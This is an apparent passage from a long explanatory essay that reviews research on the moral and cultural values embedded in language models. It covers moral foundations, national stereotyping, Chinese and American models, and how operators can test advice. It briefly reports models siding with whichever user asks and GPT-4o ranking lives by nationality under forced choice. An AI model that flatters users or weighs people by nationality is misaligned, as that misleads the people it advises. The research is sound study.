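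This is an association, because the researchers never changed the decision-maker while keeping the rest of a case the same. Committees in these cases mostly dealt with scarce resources. Of the GPT models' answers to cases that involved justice, 324 concerned committees, 27 medical teams and 6 individuals. Autonomy therefore often conflicted with justice, the principle the models favoured most, when a committee decided, and with less favoured principles when an individual did. That alone could make the models choose autonomy more often in individual cases, and the analysis didn't adjust for it. GPT-4.1 also wrote the cases, so they may reflect its assumptions about what committees and patients typically decide.

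Still, if the weight a model gives autonomy depends on its role, that would help reconcile the medical results with the family audit. In the audit, the user is the person whose life is at stake and asks what to do. In VALUEPRISM, the model plays a physician, who has duties besides carrying out the patient's wishes. GPT-5.4 scored near the top for autonomy in the audit, while its predecessor GPT-5.2 gave autonomy little weight as a physician. The two versions may differ, but the same model could also defend a person's choice more strongly as an adviser than as a doctor.

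### Corpus, post-training or professional norms

Jeripity Venkata suggests three sources for the individualist advice: self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts in the corpus; raters who mostly come from individualist societies; and users' approval of such advice.

The contrast between marriage and work best fits an explanation based on the training corpus. People who write about relationships often tell readers to put themselves first, while career guides tell them to stay professional. Developers have no obvious reason to make an assistant's advice bolder about husbands than about managers. But post-training that teaches a model to avoid risky suggestions could also produce the contrast, given the warning about the user's career in the manager dilemma.

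Claude and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average gap. Overlapping web text could explain this, but post-training could explain it equally well, because both companies train their models to help the user. Jeripity Venkata links Claude's score to Anthropic's written principles about autonomy. GPT-5.4, which doesn't have those principles, scored slightly higher, so they can't be necessary for the result. Gemini's lower score could come from its broader multilingual pretraining, as the audit proposes, or from any other difference in how Google trained it.

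The medical results point more towards post-training and professional norms. The twelve models in VALUEPRISM differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. If most of them learned from similar web text, that text alone is unlikely to explain why some gave autonomy so much less weight than others. Medical training can also improve a model's knowledge of one principle much more than another. In Hong and colleagues' tests, Google's MedGemma-27B correctly answered 41.5% of the multiple-choice questions about beneficence, compared with 15.4% for the general model it was built on. On autonomy, MedGemma-27B scored 76.5% and the general model 74.6%.

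The apparent effect of committees versus individuals matches ordinary medical ethics, in which patients consent to treatment and institutions ration it. A model could learn that division from textbooks in its corpus or from examples that clinicians wrote for post-training. The source of "healthy boundaries" is also unclear, because the phrase is common both in online writing about relationships and among therapists.

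None of these studies tested a base model. Researchers could write the audit's dilemmas as letters to an advice column, have the base version of an open model such as OLMo 3 write the replies, and compare them with the finished assistant's advice. If the base model's replies already advised wives to keep their jobs and employees to keep quiet, that contrast would have come from the corpus.

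## Authority, loyalty and the weighting of moral concerns

When a model advises a woman to ignore her father's objections to a marriage, it may be giving great weight to her wishes or little weight to his authority, and the advice alone seldom shows which. Tests based on moral foundations measure the two separately, with questions about how wrong it is to defy a parent and how wrong it is to control another adult.

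### Twenty-one models and 116 scenes

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 21 models from six companies. He used 116 one-sentence scenes that Clifford and colleagues had given to a sample of Americans for a study published in 2015. In an authority scene, a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and in a liberty scene, a man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party. Each model rated every scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For each foundation, Kirgis then calculated:

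difference = average of (model's rating − average American rating) over the foundation's scenes

If Americans gave the curfew scene 2.0 on average and a model gave it 1.5, that scene would contribute −0.5 to the model's difference on authority.

The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, particularly in OpenAI's models. These differences resemble those between American liberals, who give most weight to care and fairness, and American conservatives, who weight the moral foundations more evenly.

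Kirgis also found that newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the American average than smaller and earlier ones. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer to it. He compared the models using principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into a few axes that capture as much of the variation as possible. The main axis mostly reflected loyalty, so being further from the average largely means treating disloyalty as less serious. The more capable models were usually also newer, and companies change their post-training between versions, so the trend doesn't show that capability itself weakens a model's concern for loyalty.

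Kirgis acknowledges that his study can't determine where in pretraining or post-training the differences arise. Models from the same company clustered together, as one would expect if post-training were responsible, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. He suggests that the loyalty result arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and companies train their models to be honest. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year may only be telling the truth. New scenes could test this idea by having the employee tell competitors a lie that hurts his company. If models judged that as severely as people do, honesty would explain much of the gap.

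He compared the models with only one human sample, which was about ten years older than most of the models. If Americans have become more relaxed about disloyal employees since then, some of the gap reflects that change. He scored xAI's models and most of OpenAI's using answer probabilities, and the rest by averaging ten answers. The difference in scoring probably doesn't explain OpenAI's low loyalty ratings, because xAI's models were among the closest to the American sample.

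### Do newer models rank authority highest?

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Kirgis. It tested ten more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each comparison, a model read about two people who had each done one thing and chose the morally better person. The researchers used these choices to rate the acts with the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. Every act starts at 1,000 points. The winning act in each comparison takes points from the losing one, and it takes more when the loser has a higher rating.

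| Foundation | Average rating over ten models |
|---|---|
| Authority | 1019 |
| Loyalty | 1009 |
| Fairness | 1005 |
| Care | 994 |
| Sanctity | 972 |

Authority came first in eight models and loyalty in the other two, while sanctity came last in all ten. The differences are small. By the usual Elo formula, an act rated 1019 would beat one rated 972 about 57% of the time.

Authority can rank high either because a model rates respect for authority as very good or because it rates disrespect as only slightly bad, since the 229 acts include both good and bad ones. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that these models favour obedience. For example, if a model compares a girl who breaks her curfew with a boy who laughs at an amputee, and rates breaking the curfew as trivial, it picks the girl as the better person and the authority category gains points. The second explanation fits what Kirgis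 found, and 94 of the acts come from the same collection of scenes that he used. Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings for each foundation, so we can't tell from their ranking whether the models give authority more or less weight than people do.

The researchers mainly asked whether a model's judgement of a person is the sum of its judgements of that person's acts. When they described people by two acts each, the summed ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models ranked those people. The rest followed a pattern. For example, a person with one heroic act and one minor wrong ranked 35 points above a person with two minor good acts, although the two sums were nearly equal. People described with a loyalty-related act ranked about 10 points higher than the sum predicted, and those described with a care-related act ranked about 9 points lower. A model's ratings of single acts therefore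 don't fully predict how it would judge, for example, a disloyal friend who has also been generous.

### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

Those tests asked models for their own judgements, whereas Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked models to predict other people's in *Moral stereotyping in large language models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026). *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study in detail. The human answers came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who had completed a questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated ten times how the average person in each country would answer each question. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

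They measured the overall error for a country as a distance across the six foundations:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's estimate for a foundation and h is the human average. If all six estimates are half a point too low, the distance is √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.2. The distance is the same if they are all half a point too high, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the errors.

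The distances were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate the care and authority foundations in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. Zewail said in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are."

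The language of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages, questioned the models in those languages and found the same underestimates. A questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, gave the same pattern across 63 countries.

The meaning of "less morally concerned" is less certain. People in some countries may tend to choose higher numbers on any questionnaire. A model that missed this tendency would still predict their answers wrongly, but its error would be about how they use rating scales rather than how much they care about right and wrong. The main sample also came from the internet, and people who answer online surveys may be better educated and more connected to other countries than their neighbours.

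Models also make countries look too similar. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models from the United States, Europe and China answer the same questionnaire as people from 19 cultural backgrounds. The human answers varied most between countries on authority, loyalty and purity, but Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the same answers on authority and loyalty whatever background it was given. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Qwen 2.5 7B came closer to the human answers than Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper doesn't explain the scale of its error measure. One model's average difference for Japan is 4.3, but two answers on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4. The figures are therefore safer to use for ranking than for judging the size of the errors.

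### Misjudging a value and lacking it

A survey of Nigerians can correct a model's factual mistake that Nigerians care little about purity, but no survey can prove the model's own rating of a purity violation as trivial wrong, because that rating isn't a claim about anyone.

Two findings suggest that models don't simply attribute their own values to other people. The models that Kirgis tested judged violations of authority less severely than Americans did, but Zewail and colleagues found that models overestimate how much Americans care about authority. If models assumed that Americans share their outlook, they should underestimate it instead. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different questionnaires and only some of the same models.

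The two problems also harm users in different ways. Suppose a man in Casablanca wants to tell his grandparents about his divorce without offending them. He has already decided to respect their values, so the model's own view of divorce matters little. But if the model underestimates how strongly they feel about purity, it may tell him that they won't mind. More accurate information about Morocco would fix that advice, but it wouldn't necessarily change the model's advice to someone who asks whether to divorce.

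### Models built in China and the United States

The evidence conflicts on whether Chinese models weigh authority and loyalty more heavily than American ones, as they should if a model's values came from the country that built it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with ten models from each country. The models answered the moral foundations questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, abortion and casual sex are justifiable. The paper compares their answers with those of about 500 people from each country on the questionnaire and more than 2,000 from each on the survey.

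They first rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero, so that a habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't matter. They then calculated the cosine similarity of a model's answers, a, and a person's answers, b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

A score of 1 means the two rank and space the items identically, and a score near 0 means their answers are unrelated. Every model was more similar to the American participants than to the Chinese ones. On the questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, and it was no smaller for Chinese models. On the survey, it was about 0.3, and only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was Chinese brought its answers slightly closer to Chinese people's.

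Three other comparisons found a difference between the two countries' models. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism on a scale from −2 to 2, while Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. For power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot 0.76. One question concerned an engineer, Meiling, who must choose between a project that could define her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her project first, and ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put "autonomy" first and Chinese models favour "harmony".

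The third comparison shows how the choice of questions can produce such a contrast. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two American and two Chinese models agreed with statements from an online debating site. For instance, the American models supported a ban on unpaid internships, and the Chinese models opposed it. The researchers concluded that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed, including greater acceptance of hierarchy in China.

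However, the main comparison used only statements that one group accepted and the other rejected. Agreeing and disagreeing earn opposite scores, so these statements always put the two groups on opposite sides of zero. The average scores over all the relevant statements look quite different. They run from −2 to 2, and positive numbers mean more acceptance of hierarchy or more individualism.

| Model | Hierarchy, asked in English | Hierarchy, asked in Chinese | Individualism, asked in English | Individualism, asked in Chinese |
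|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | −0.52 | −0.31 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.22 | −0.43 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

All four models leaned towards equality and individualism in both languages. Only Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral. DeepSeek-R1 was more egalitarian than GPT-4.1, and became more so when the researchers asked in Chinese. The scores are imprecise, because the four people who checked the scoring differed by more than a point on average when rating how a statement related to hierarchy or individualism.

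### Why the comparisons disagree

Separating the two questions resolves part of the conflict. Suppose the average Chinese person scores 0 on a scale of individualism and the average American scores 10. If American models score 9 and Chinese models 7, the Chinese models are more collectivist than the American ones but still closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues' survey results follow this pattern, though the difference between the two groups of models is very small.

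The studies also measured different values. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the care questions contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans. American participants and models from both countries rated pro-care statements as describing them very well, while Chinese participants gave those statements average ratings. Leaving out the care questions closed about a third of the gap between the models' similarity to Americans and their similarity to Chinese participants. The gap widened without the authority questions, because the models resembled Americans less on authority than on other foundations. So Haslett and colleagues' result doesn't mean that Chinese models share American views on obedience, and it could be consistent with a Chinese preference for hierarchy at work.

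This doesn't explain ERNIE Bot's clearly collectivist scores. A later ERNIE model was among the ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested, and it too was closer to Americans on the questionnaire. The model version and the task may both matter. Fenech-Borg and colleagues found the strongest contrasts when a model had to choose between two values in a dilemma and the weakest when it completed a sentence. A forced choice can turn a slight difference in preference into opposite answers. Fenech-Borg and colleagues also asked each question only once, at a temperature that lets answers vary, and their methods section names ERNIE Bot only as an example of the kind of Chinese model they used. Because they compared only one model from each country, they can't distinguish a national difference from a difference between two companies.

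Haslett and colleagues' conclusion is better supported because it rests on 20 models, repeated answers and human participants from both countries. But it applies only to models from 2025 and earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' newer group, authority came first in all four American models and four of the six Chinese ones, so that ranking, whatever it measures, doesn't divide the models by country.

A model can know a lot about Chinese culture and still rate filial duty as an American would. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, found that Chinese models generally answered questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry better than American ones, but those questions didn't test how the models weigh moral concerns.

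Chinese regulation requires models to reflect "socialist core values", so Chinese developers probably didn't intend their models' American leaning. Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, because the companies don't publish their training data. They suggest that it may come from the amount of English text on the web, or that some Chinese developers may have trained on answers from American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. The distillation experiments on American party preferences show that opinions can spread this way even when the answers contain no opinions. Haslett and colleagues also point out that companies everywhere train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is what the care foundation measures. This could explain the results on care, but it fits the survey less well, because people disagree about whether smacking a child or having casual sex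 is harmful.

### Could the default be right?

A difference between a model's answers and a population's isn't necessarily a fault. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that answers "never" is far from the average Tajik answer, but few people would want its developer to change that.

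Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this conflict between representing people's values and protecting their rights. They used three language models to check five models' survey answers against the articles of the Universal Declaration and the three regional charters. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three checking models classified it as one. According to the paper, BLOOM and Qwen, the models least aligned with WEIRD values, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce violations.

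The first column of figures below is a rank correlation showing how strongly a model's similarity to a country's people rises with that country's political rights. The other columns give the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Correlation with political rights | Universal Declaration | Asian charter (ASEAN) | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
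| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

The 2% to 4% figure is the gap between those two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the most WEIRD of the five, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Declaration, and a higher rate than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 did best under all four documents, but it was also more capable than GPT-3.5 and had different post-training. Five models are too few to show that weaker Western values lead to more violations.

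The count of violations is doubtful too. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although saying that something happens isn't approving of it. Other answers do endorse unequal treatment. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

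Zhou and colleagues checked the judges against 150 answers that two of the researchers had classified by hand, and the judges were right 91% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that never reported a violation would be right 86% of the time if about 14% of the answers were violations.

### Rights, averages and consent

The study's numbers are weak, but the argument behind it doesn't depend on them. If some moral views are better than others, a model that moves towards the average view of every society will sometimes move towards a worse view. So an individualist default may be right in some cases, even if the model acquired it only because certain people wrote more of the web.

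One reply is that human rights charters were shaped by their history and aren't a neutral standard, so a developer who chooses one is already making a moral choice. The United Nations had 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Zhou and colleagues stress that African, Asian and Latin American states were among its supporters. They also note that later charters differ in emphasis, with the African charter giving more room to group rights and the ASEAN and Arab charters giving more weight to state sovereignty and local values.

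This reply shows only that a charter isn't neutral, not that it is wrong. Every moral view comes from a particular culture, and so do the customs that a less individualist model would follow. If coming from a particular culture were enough to discredit a principle, it would discredit the duty to obey one's father as well as the right to marry without his permission.

Another objection concerns researchers' use of averages as a standard. The survey records which views are mainstream in a country, but that doesn't show that the people who have to live by those views consent to them. Nearly a quarter of the Tajik respondents said that beating a wife is never justified. A woman who asks a model about her violent husband may share that view, and an answer that followed the national average would then favor the majority's view over hers. Matching averages can therefore fail the people a more representative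 model should serve.

The same reasoning limits the case for an individualist default. A woman in Lagos may want to live with her father and care for him because she values that life. A model that assumes she needs help leaving ignores her consent just as much as one that assumes she must stay. Consent is a reason for the model to find out what she wants, but not a reason to rank independence above duty in advance.

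Newer models have moved towards care and away from authority and loyalty. Kirgis had predicted this shift for larger models, partly because reasoning encourages a model to weigh trade-offs instead of applying rules strictly. But the trend doesn't establish that better reasoning leads to better morals, or that Americans, rather than the models, are wrong about loyalty, because post-training changed along with capability. A company that rewarded deference could presumably have made its most capable model the most deferential.

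Human rights also settle only some of the conflicts that people bring to a model. They rule out beating a wife and forcing a daughter to marry, so a developer can defend a firm default on such conflicts by appealing to rights that most governments have accepted. They don't settle how much a joke about one's employer matters, or whether an eldest child should take a job abroad while ageing parents struggle at home, and appealing to them gives no reason to prefer the child's plans to the parents' needs. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas include both kinds of conflict, with the arranged marriage as well as the job abroad.

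## Why users and operators do not notice the assumptions

A person who asks a model about a family conflict usually gets one fluent answer, with no sign that other advice was possible. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, writes in The Jakarta Post about a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian how to handle a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian that he should put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin argues that Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and harmony. His friend was sceptical enough to notice the mismatch, but Barkin argues that many users would have missed it.

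The conversation led Barkin to question ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian for his study, *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI* (2026). One test, which the University of Puget Sound also describes, used the word "malu". Dictionaries translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when he only used the word in a scenario, all three treated malu as a private emotion, and one answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

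A correct definition would have reassured an Indonesian who checked a model by asking what malu means, even though the model's advice ignored that meaning. These illustrations don't show how often this happens. Someone who tells a chatbot that they feel malu may also simply want to feel better.

Barkin contrasts chatbots with foreign films. Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano interpreted Bollywood films through their own Islamic values, which they could do because they knew the films were foreign, but a chatbot's sympathetic reply in the user's own language has no visible country of origin.

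### Feedback from satisfied users

Users who share an assumption have no reason to question it. A woman in Chicago who believes that adults should decide for themselves where to live will see advice to accept a distant job as common sense. If she rates the answer, she will probably rate it highly. A user with different values may also rate it highly because it was clear and kind, or may not rate it. Asking again seldom reveals the assumption, because models often give almost exactly the same answer, as they did on the clinical cases.

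Average ratings also hide dissatisfaction in small groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users share the model's assumption and 95% of them approve of its advice, while only 60% of the other 100 approve. Overall approval is (855 + 60) / 1,000, or 91.5%. If approval in the smaller group fell by another 10 points, the overall figure would fall by one point. To see the problem, a company would have to know which users share the assumption, and people rarely tell a chatbot their views on matters such as how families should work.

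### A local language without local values

Fluency is weak evidence of local values. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models first solve a task largely independently of the language they have to answer in, and then translate the result. A model can therefore write good Indonesian while expressing ideas it learned mostly from other languages, though those ideas aren't necessarily American.

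*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested whether a model's values change with the language used. The researchers took 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, each asking how justifiable something is on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini answered every question ten times in each survey language. For countries surveyed in several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of that country's questionnaires.

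The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation did not match the differences between populations. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they varied much less than the survey data and stayed in the range typical of WEIRD countries. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating in almost every language, more strictly than most populations do. The exception was political violence, on which the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did.

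The paper contradicts itself on whether the model is stricter or more permissive on the personal questions than people outside the WEIRD countries. It describes the model as more restrictive, but it also reports that the model's answers cluster in the WEIRD range and that WEIRD populations are more accepting, which implies that the model is more permissive. The finding of reduced variation is safer to rely on.

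Part of that reduction comes from the study's design. The prompts named no country, so Egypt and Morocco, both surveyed in Arabic, shared one set of answers. 86% of Kenya's questionnaires were in English, so Kenya's score was mostly the same as Britain's. But the same thing happens when a Kenyan writes to a chatbot in English without mentioning Kenya.

### The moral of the story

Wu and Piper (2026) used a task closer to ordinary conversation in *Lessons Without Borders?*. They took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each summary into the languages of all 14 countries. Three people per language read each summary and wrote down its moral, which gave 588 human answers. Seven models did the same after being told to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The researchers used software that turns sentences into lists of numbers to measure how similar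 two morals were in meaning.

Nearly all the models gave morals that varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. Two small models gave morals that varied more than people's, but those morals resembled human ones less, so the extra variation probably came from poor quality.

The missing variety is only partly cultural. Two people who wrote in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average for two people who wrote in the same language was only 0.011 higher, and this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So most of the human variation was between individuals. The models gave too few different readings of a story, which is a broader problem than giving everyone a Western reading.

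Wu and Piper then showed readers pairs of morals for five of the stories and asked which they preferred. In more than 2,100 judgements, readers slightly favoured morals by people from their own country and language. But they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those by their compatriots. One reason may be that the models named widely shared values such as security and benevolence more explicitly, and mentioned rarer ones such as power and pleasure less often. A developer who trained a model on these preferences would reward less varied answers, and every reader could be satisfied with them.

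### What an operator's tests leave out

An operator is an organisation that builds a service on a model, such as a company that offers a family advice app in Jakarta. Unlike a single user, an operator can compare thousands of answers before launch, but its usual tests can still miss the model's assumptions.

An operator who tests an app only in English learns only how it treats people who write in English. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that existing rules for overseeing models largely assume English-centred data and users who are all alike. Differences between languages are easiest to measure for safety. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that models produce harmful content 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in languages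 such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. An English-only test would miss differences in advice in the same way, although these figures don't concern values.

Human raters help reveal an assumption only if some of them would object to it. Ten raters from one city may all approve of advice to move out because they apply the same standard, which users in another country may not share. The operator may take their agreement as a sign that the ratings are reliable.

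Many operators use another language model to judge responses because it is cheap and fast. A judge trained on text similar to the first model's may give "listen to your mother, but the decision is yours" full marks for balance and miss that the last clause settles who decides. The choice of judge can also change the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini labelled the values in Wu and Piper's morals, Gemini marked values as present substantially more often than GPT-4o did.

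The system prompt may also contribute through what it omits. If it asks only for friendly, concise answers, users get the model's default assumptions. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer survey questions as a typical human being. Its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. An operator in Jakarta whose system prompt never mentions Indonesia may be giving its users the same defaults.

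A regional model may still have the assumptions of the model it was built from. Barkin points out that SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, built for the Indian language Kannada, started from American models. Bhatia and colleagues found that further training can change a model's stances quickly, so these models may have acquired local values, but an operator would have to test them to find out.

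### Why survey scores change

When testers use a questionnaire to find a model's values, the result depends heavily on how they ask. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by giving the political compass test to ten models. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to pick one of the test's four answer options. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so for one of the 62 statements.

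Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues also asked two of the models to write blog posts and opinion pieces about the same statements. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test mostly disagreed in its writing, and no statement changed in the other direction. Most of the changes on social questions were towards the libertarian end, so the models looked more favourable to authority in the questionnaire than in their essays. A general tendency to disagree in free text could also explain these changes.

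In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found similar problems in five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the options, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. With four options, a model would move that far if its answers shifted by one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions. A change in layout can therefore make a model appear to move from one country's values to another's.

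In another test, the models compared pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Their preference between those two styles changed significantly when they played a career coach or an applicant instead of a hiring manager. Preferences about power distance, the measure closest to authority, hardly changed under any variation in this task, so stability differs by subject.

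Forcing a model to choose can produce the most dramatic results. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale that required a preference, and again found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may still have a leaning, since its developer may have trained it to give the neutral answer. But the ranking describes what GPT-4o does when it must choose, and a user who asks about the value of lives would probably get the neutral answer.

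### Leanings that survive rewording

Models can have consistent leanings even when their scores are unstable. Röttger and colleagues checked two models with ten versions of the wording, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass every time, although their positions within it moved a good deal. The models' open answers were slightly more stable than their multiple-choice ones. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on different questionnaires. Those questionnaires may share the same faults, so it helps to test models with open dilemmas too. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, all three models scored high on autonomy in all ten dilemmas. Khan and colleagues say their own results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

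The direction of a model's leaning is therefore often more reliable than its size. Repeated sampling helps to establish the direction, but it only rules out chance. An operator who asks one version of a question 100 times learns precisely how the model answers that version, but changing a verb might still reverse the result. A leaning is convincing when it appears in repeated samples, in reworded questions, and when the same conflict is presented from each side.

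### A check with one dilemma

An operator can test for all of this with a single conflict. Suppose a daughter has a job offer in another city and her mother wants her to stay at home. In half of the prompts the daughter asks what to do, and in the rest the mother asks how to respond. Half of each set names Indonesia and half names no country, and the operator writes every prompt in both English and Indonesian. This gives eight versions. If the operator words each version five ways and runs each wording ten times, the model produces 400 answers.

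For each combination of country and language, let d be the percentage of answers that favour the job when the daughter asks, and m the percentage when the mother asks:

leaning = (d + m) / 2 − 50

siding with the user = (d − m) / 2

If d is 90 and m is 70, the leaning towards the daughter's choice is 30 and the tendency to side with the user is 10. If d is 90 and m is 10, the leaning is zero and the tendency to side with the user is 40, so the model mostly supports whoever is asking. A zero leaning only rules out a general preference for one side of this conflict. That doesn't make it the correct result, since there is no reason to think an even split is the right advice.

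| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What no difference could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia named or no country named | The default answer fits some other setting | The default already fits Indonesia, or the model ignored the country |
| English or Indonesian | The language changes the advice, or key words differ in meaning | Both groups get the same advice, whether or not it suits them |
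| Daughter asks or mother asks | The model partly sides with the user | The leaning doesn't depend on who asks |
| Indonesian raters or raters from elsewhere | The advice depends on a standard that one group doesn't share | The groups share the standard, or both were judging the style |

Comparing answers across languages needs the most care. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, point out that answers in two languages can disagree purely because a word means something different in each. If the Indonesian prompt says the daughter feels *malu* and the English one says she feels ashamed, the two prompts pose different problems. Bilingual speakers should check the prompts before anyone interprets a difference between the answers.

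The raters should come from the places concerned, differ in age and region, and not know which version produced each answer. Asking which answer they like isn't enough, because Wu and Piper's readers preferred the model's morals even to those of their compatriots. It is more useful to ask whether they would give this advice to a relative, and whom the answer treats as the decision-maker. Mixing in an answer by a local counsellor would show whether the raters can recognise advice that fits.

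Factual questions that don't name a place are a quick extra test. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, collects 2,156 of them in 12 languages, about subjects such as laws, dates and measurements. If a model is asked a question in Indonesian and answers with American law, the operator knows that something is wrong. But a correct answer about Indonesian law wouldn't show that the model's family advice reflects Indonesian norms too.

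### What naming a country changes

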